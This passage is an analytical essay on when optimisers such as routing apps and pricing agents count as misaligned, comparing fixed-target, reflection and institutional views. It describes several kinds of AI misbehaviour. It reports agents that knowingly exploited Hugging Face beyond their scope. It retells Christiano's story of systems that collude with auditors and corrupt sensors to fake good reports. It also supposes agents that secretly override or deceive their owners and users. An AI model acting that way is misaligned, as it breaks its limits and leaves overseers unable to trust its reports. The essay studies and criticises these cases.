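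Of the roughly 940 markets that the first screen does not flag, only two would be harmful, so the chance that an unflagged market is harmful is about 0.2%, down from 1%. The regulator can therefore use public records to narrow 1,000 markets to fewer than 60, then ask the sellers in those markets for their logs and costs.

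## Judging whether the optimiser is misaligned

If records show that trips have taken longer since a routing app arrived, an evaluator has to work out how much of the delay the app caused before calling it misaligned. Even if the app did cause the delay, that verdict may be unfair, because an optimiser can cause harm while doing exactly what it should. The fault may lie with its owner, its rivals or the rules they all follow.

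### What 30 drivers cost the other 70

If a trip on a road takes $10 + x/10$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it, the trip takes 20 minutes with 100 drivers. An app routes 30 of them. If those 30 had stayed at home, the trip would have taken 17 minutes, so they added 3 minutes to each of the other 70 trips, or 210 minutes in total.

This is the effect of the 30 trips, which may differ from the effect of the app. If the 30 drivers would otherwise have taken a road that always takes 22 minutes, the app saves them 60 minutes in total and delays other drivers by 210, a net loss of 150 minutes. If they would have chosen the same route without the app, it changed nothing.

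The 70 also delay the 30. Without the 70, the 30 would have needed 13 minutes, so each of the 30 lost 7 minutes, which is again 210 minutes in total. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that harms of this kind are reciprocal. Deciding who should give way therefore requires a further reason, such as that the 70 live along the road or that the city built it for local traffic.

An evaluator also cannot simply add such figures up. If delay means every minute above the 10 that an empty road takes, the 100 drivers suffer 1,000 minutes of delay in total. Removing the 30 would cut the delay by 510 minutes, and removing the 70 would cut it by 910. These cuts add up to 1,420 minutes, more than the total delay, because both include the 420 minutes that the two groups impose on each other. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, avoids this double counting by averaging what each group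 adds over every order in which the groups could arrive. The 30 add 90 minutes if they come first and 510 if they come second, so their share is the average, 300 minutes. The share of the 70 is the remaining 700.

### When others would fill the gap

Now suppose that three rival apps send 10 drivers each down the road, and that the only other people who know about it are its 70 regular drivers. Each app has many more users on another road that always takes 20 minutes. If one app shuts down, the trip on the first road drops to 19 minutes, but then the other two apps send 10 more drivers between them and it takes 20 again. Each app can therefore truthfully report that removing it would change nothing. Yet if all three shut down, the regular drivers would save 210 minutes in total. The 30 app users gain nothing in return, since the other road would also have taken them 20 minutes.

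The Shapley value assigns 70 minutes to each of the three apps, because it averages over every order in which they could have arrived, and whichever arrived first would have added all 210 minutes and the others none. That seems a fair way to divide the total, but it doesn't show what would happen if one app stopped.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known answer to puzzles like this. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died, yet both did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act harms nobody by itself. To avoid including everyone's acts, Parfit limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.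 In the road example, that group is the three apps.

Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that an act that usually changes nothing can still have a small chance of a large effect. If a butcher orders chickens 25 at a time, buying one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average. This reasoning applies to the apps only if rivals sometimes fail to fill the gap when an app withdraws its drivers. An app that withdraws its 10 drivers saves the regular drivers 7 minutes on average if rivals fill the gap nine times in ten, and nothing if they always fill it.

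Julia Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) argues that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference, as long as the result might still not happen for lack of such acts. An app that withdraws could help in this sense if the others might follow, but not if they are certain to stay. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) ties responsibility to taking part intentionally in a joint project. That fits sellers who knowingly pool their data much better than it fits drivers who have never heard of one another. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005), on global warming, argues that one drive for pleasure isn't wrong merely because driving in general does harm, and that the main duty to act falls on governments.

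An evaluator can use Parfit's smallest group to choose which optimisers to test together, and Kagan's calculation to check whether restraining just one of them would do any good. But both are about responsibility, and an optimiser can share in a harm without being misaligned, just as both guns in Parfit's example worked perfectly.

### A target fixed in advance

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann argues for what may be called the *fixed-target view*, that an optimiser is aligned if it pursues a target someone set before seeing the results. Großmann defines misalignment as deviation from a specified target, such as what the user or developer intended. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so unless someone specifies it beforehand, almost any bad result can later be called "unintended". Results also depend on accidents and on events outside the optimiser,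 so an aligned system can do harm and a misaligned one can do none. A harmful outcome therefore can't establish misalignment by itself.

Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the knowledge and intentions of the time, the system did well. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone who judged by results alone would have to call the system misaligned. It is also unclear how many years that person should wait before judging.

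The same problem arises in negligence law, where an act is judged by what people could have known when they acted. In an experiment that Großmann cites, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people about a city's precautions against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions. Most of those who judged the same decision after learning that a flood had happened called it negligent. An evaluator who first sees the side street when it is already jammed is in the second group's position.

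Critics can object that this view excuses foreseeable harm. Suppose a firm writes down "the fastest route for each user" as its app's target, learns from its own simulations that the app will jam a side street at 20% adoption, and releases it anyway. The app still counts as aligned. But the comparison with negligence law counts against the firm, because a court would ask what harm it could foresee, including harm to outsiders. Großmann likewise wants those who deploy AI agents, or supply them with resources, to remain accountable for the effects. The firm could also have put a harm margin into the target. The view therefore moves the blame from the app to its owner, which seems right here. The drawback is that outsiders learn nothing useful from the label "aligned" unless the target mentioned them.

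Some intentions are obvious without a record, which weakens the premise that intentions are unobservable. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, one of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and continued because its peers were doing it. METR called the attack a misalignment incident. That verdict doesn't depend on hindsight, because the agent had identified the limit before crossing it. A routing app that fills a side street with traffic, by contrast, has crossed no such limit.

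Fixed targets can also become outdated. Großmann describes a *performative target shift*, in which an AI system changes the preferences by which people later judge it. After ten years of routing apps, residents may no longer expect quiet streets. Under a target set before the apps, the lost quiet would then still count as harm even though people have stopped minding it, while a new target would partly reflect the apps' influence. The best an evaluator can do is probably to record when the target was set and review it on a schedule, so that nobody can rewrite it in response to one bad result.

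### What principals would reject on reflection

On the *reflection view*, an optimiser is misaligned if it helps produce an outcome that its principals would reject after thinking it over. The discussion of Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a good test of this view.

In the story, companies and armies hand their work to machine-learning systems that humans can no longer follow, so people judge the systems by results. In early scandals, an automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond with more sensors, more audits and penalties for fraud that comes to light later. Everything then looks fine for years. In the end the systems corrupt the sensors, so every report is good even though humans are dead or powerless.

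Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on existential risk from AI, asked Christiano whether he meant that the machines were misaligned as a collection or individually. Christiano answered that each machine was misaligned. Each one searches for plans that people will judge to be good in hindsight, regardless of whether people get what they want. He added that this was not a story about helpful machines whose interactions defeated their efforts.

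So the story describes the same specification gap in every machine, not a helpful optimiser becoming misaligned by interacting with others. Christiano also dislikes defining alignment as producing good outcomes. The reasons he gave were about particular decisions. The systems behind the Ponzi scheme could predict that customers would be unhappy when they found out, and went ahead anyway. The reflection view is broader because it starts from the outcome.

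The argument that the optimiser is misaligned first assumes that what people want includes what they would want after careful thought. The philosopher Iason Gabriel calls these ideal preferences in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), and distinguishes them from instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, interests and values. A driver may ask for the fastest route and regularly choose side streets, yet on reflection prefer a city where nobody cuts through them. The assumption is plausible, but people will reach different conclusions on reflection, and an app can only guess at them.

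The view also assumes that the optimiser could foresee its principal's objection, and so wasn't really serving the principal if it went ahead. Advanced AI agents may be able to do this, but the two pricing rules that pushed a book about flies to $23.7 million couldn't, because they only multiplied prices. For simple programs like these, we have to ask whether the people who wrote them could have foreseen the objection.

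The hardest part of the test is deciding what counts as rejecting. In Braess's network with 4,000 app users, every driver would reject the rise in trip time from 65 to 80 minutes. But no driver would reject the route the app chose, because the alternative took 85 minutes. Every app in that city is therefore misaligned if the test is about the outcome, but none is if the test is about the decision, as in Christiano's examples.

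Christiano and Critch disagreed about a similar case from Critch's story about automated companies. A board of directors tells its automated chief executive to stop checking in, because the meetings slow the company down and its rivals don't hold them. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they never reach an agreement. Critch considered the chief executive still highly aligned with its board, which had asked for speed, and thought the failure was in bargaining between the boards. Christiano called the chief executive misaligned because it keeps the board happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants.

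The dispute is partly about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding a high degree up to perfection, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The dispute is also partly about facts that an evaluator could check. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading, and Critch replied that the board had already given up such talks, perhaps after a warning. The fault lies mainly with the board if the AI warned it clearly and was told to carry on, but Christiano's verdict is better if the AI could see where things were heading and kept quiet.

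This also helps answer the objection that the reflection view holds one agent responsible for what everyone does. A routing app that holds back its 10 drivers can't shorten the trip if its rivals send 10 more, so it would be unreasonable to call it misaligned for failing to do so. The app can still tell its users and the city that the road is filling up. Other participants in the discussion thought that honest warnings would help a lot, because governments with trustworthy AI advisers would have strong reasons to agree on limits before a catastrophe. Critch was less hopeful, and put the chance of a race to the bottom on AI safety between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more. Even if the optimists are right about extinction, their argument applies only weakly to traffic, because few people will negotiate to save three minutes a day.

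When the principals are sellers, an agreement among their pricing agents is itself the harm. If the agents fall into a price war that every seller would reject on reflection, a deal among the agents to end it would satisfy all the sellers, but buyers would pay higher prices.

### Groups and institutions

The *institutional view* holds that an evaluator must also judge alignment at the level of groups and the institutions that set their rules. Its moral premise is that people other than the user have claims on an optimiser. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that neither human intentions nor the common formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives an AI system enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that the usual justification for both is of the wrong kind. It proposes aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process instead. *The Ethics of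 Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly judges a system by whether it serves both its users and the wider public under principles that the society has adopted for itself, which may vary with the activity and local custom.

A second premise is that an evaluator who inspects one optimiser at a time can't tell whether these claims have been met. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI agents that organise medical aid after an earthquake. They share the goal of delivering the aid, but the charity's agent prioritises the people in greatest need, two governments' agents prioritise their own citizens, and the transport company's agent tries to keep costs down. Even if each agent serves its principal faithfully and completes the shared task, the aid could still go to the wrong people.

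Carichon and colleagues therefore propose *holistic alignment*. An agent meets this standard if its objectives fit with those of the other agents, it respects users' differing preferences and values, and it ensures humanity's well-being. They accept that there may be no solution that satisfies everyone, and suggest choosing among *Pareto-optimal* solutions, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. That doesn't narrow the choice much. Even giving all the aid to one country can be Pareto-optimal, because any other plan would give that country less.

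Critch also holds a version of the institutional view. Making every AI system serve its own user better "turns up the volume" on individual wishes and may speed society towards a bad result. Critch wants systems that fit into society, with features such as transparency and visible fairness.

This second premise has good support, since the experiments with teams of AI agents and with groups of opinionated copies both found that good individual behaviour need not carry over to the group. A simple feedback loop can produce the same effect with a single program. Großmann describes research on predictive policing in which more patrols in a district lead to more recorded crime there, and the program then sends still more patrols. This can happen even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever the police go. LaCroix adds that the communities most affected by such programs have the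 least access to ways of correcting them.

The moral premise is easier to dispute, because someone has to decide which process is fair. Großmann finds the proposal more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That is a difficulty, although cities already set speed limits and tolls through procedures that most residents accept even when they disagree about the result.

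A more practical objection is that the view leaves nobody to correct, since a judge can't send an order to "the traffic system". Carichon and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents can't be held accountable individually for what they produce, especially when several answer to the same authority. LaCroix answers that alignment is a matter of governance, so we should correct the process for setting objectives, evaluating systems and letting affected people contest the results. This works only if the evaluator names an institution with the power to act. On the road with three apps, the city could impose a toll worth 3 minutes of travel time on everyone except the regular drivers. The app users would then gain nothing by switching from the 20-minute road, and the regular drivers' trip would stay at 17 minutes.

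Großmann also warns of a regress. An aligned group interacts with other groups and institutions, so someone has to establish alignment again at the next level. For example, the toll might push traffic into the neighbouring town. Every evaluation stops at some boundary, so the regress is a reason to state that boundary and check for effects that cross it.

### Four questions for three optimisers

Four questions can help an evaluator make progress without first choosing among these views. Was the harm foreseeable? Did the optimiser have a less harmful option? Did it have the authority to take that option? Would its principal have approved of what it did?

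Suppose a government tries to cut the country's energy use by paying factories to install efficient furnaces, and total use rises by 15% because of the programme. The agency in charge could have foreseen some rebound, since economists often expect a broad programme to lose about half its savings. A rise in total use was much less predictable, unless the agency had evidence that demand for the factories' products responds strongly to price. Combining the subsidy with a cap or a tax might have been possible, but an energy agency usually has no power to impose either and could only have asked the legislature to do so. The legislators wanted lower energy use, so they would not approve of the result.

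The routing app's harm is now foreseeable, given the experience of towns like Leonia and the simulations of Los Angeles and Rome. The app also has less harmful options, such as the small diversions that Google tried in ten cities. It can reasonably claim authority to make those diversions, since its users lose almost nothing, but it has no authority to add ten minutes to someone's trip for the sake of strangers. Each driver would approve of their own route, but many would disapprove of the combined effect of all the routes.

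A pricing agent that keeps prices well above the competitive level is a different case. Researchers have shown since 2020 that such programs can do this, so a firm that installs one today can't claim surprise. The agent could nearly always do less harm by charging less, but whether it has the authority to do so depends on its instructions. A seller who asked for the highest long-run profit did not authorise it to give up profit. The seller would probably be delighted with the outcome unless it led to a court case, and the defendants who settled the rent-software case may feel differently now. On the reflection view, whether a pricing agent is aligned can therefore depend, oddly, on how likely the authorities are to catch its owner.

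The answers lead to these verdicts:

| Optimiser | Fixed-target view | Reflection view | Institutional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace programme that tracked energy per ton, although the law asked for lower total use | Misaligned | Misaligned if the agency could foresee the rise | Misaligned, along with the rules that set no cap |
| Routing app told to find the fastest route | Aligned | Misaligned if the test is the outcome, aligned if it is the decision | The apps and the road rules are misaligned together |
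| Pricing agent told to maximise profit | Aligned, unless the target included a limit on prices | Aligned if the seller would welcome the result | Misaligned, because buyers' claims count |

The views agree most about the furnace programme, because it pursued something other than what its principal had asked for. If the agency had aimed at total energy use but forecast demand badly, it would have been mistaken rather than misaligned under the fixed-target view. The views disagree most about the pricing agent, where one person benefits and others pay. An evaluator using either of the first two views would find nothing wrong with a market in which every buyer overpays.

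### Reporting a split verdict

When the views disagree, a bare "misaligned" or "aligned" will mislead half its readers. A seller may take "aligned" to mean that the product is harmless, while a tenants' group may take "misaligned" to mean that the program disobeyed its owner. The evaluator should say with whose wishes the optimiser is aligned, and give the facts on which the verdict turns. For one of the three apps on the crowded road, a useful finding might read as follows:

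> The app gave its users the fastest route available, which was the target its owner set before release. Closing this app alone would save regular drivers no time, because drivers using rival apps would fill the road, but closing all three apps would save regular drivers 210 minutes a day. The firm could foresee this loss and did not warn the city. The city could prevent it with a toll.

Someone who holds any of the three views could accept all of this and act on it. Being able to act matters more than the label, because each view points to a different fix. If the target was wrong, the owner can rewrite it. If the app didn't show its users something they would want to know, the developer can change it so that it does. Neither fix would help regular drivers on this road as long as the rivals carry on, so here the city has to act.

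The finding should also give the evidence that the harm was foreseeable and say when that evidence was produced. A simulation the firm ran before release is much stronger evidence than one the evaluator ran afterwards, because whoever designed the later one already knew where the traffic jam was.

### Optimisers that override their users

Blaming optimisers for social harm gives developers a reason to build optimisers that act on their own judgement of social welfare. In the earlier example, the app's 30 users would take a 22-minute road without it. If the app secretly sent them back to that road, they would lose 60 minutes in total and the other drivers would save 210, so the deception would count as a success if we simply added up the minutes.

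The accuracy of the sum depends on how well the app forecasts what everyone else will do. If users of rival apps take the 30 empty places, the app's own users still lose their 60 minutes and the regular drivers gain nothing. The app also has no information about what its users' time is worth to them, and one of the 30 may be driving a sick child to hospital.

Even a correct forecast wouldn't give the app the right to decide. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Current methods of instilling values may not achieve this. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), a notice of an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, reports their argument that three leading methods do not give a controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy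 where reasonable people disagree. The methods are collecting moral judgements from the crowd, training on human feedback, and training on a written constitution. A developer who trained an app to weigh commuters against residents would settle a local political dispute for every city.

Suppose a pricing agent decides that its owner's customers are poor and secretly cuts prices below what the owner wants. The customers benefit, but neither the owner nor later auditors can trust the agent's reports any more. The owner will also replace the agent with an obedient program as soon as they discover the discount, so the benefit is unlikely to last.

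An optimiser still doesn't have to do whatever its user asks. It can obey a street closure or price limit set by a public authority, because residents can vote that authority out or challenge its decision in court. In some public settings the standard should be higher still. In an article on justice and AI for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that certain systems must meet a standard of public justification and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. A program that allocates public housing would be a natural candidate, and its duties to applicants would hold even if the official using it wanted something else.

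It seems acceptable for an ordinary routing app to choose a route for the driver, but not to deceive the driver. It may pick the less crowded of two routes that take about the same time, provided the firm is open about doing so. If the less crowded route takes five minutes longer, the app can show both and let the driver decide. Some drivers will accept the longer trip, and the driver with the sick child can refuse it.
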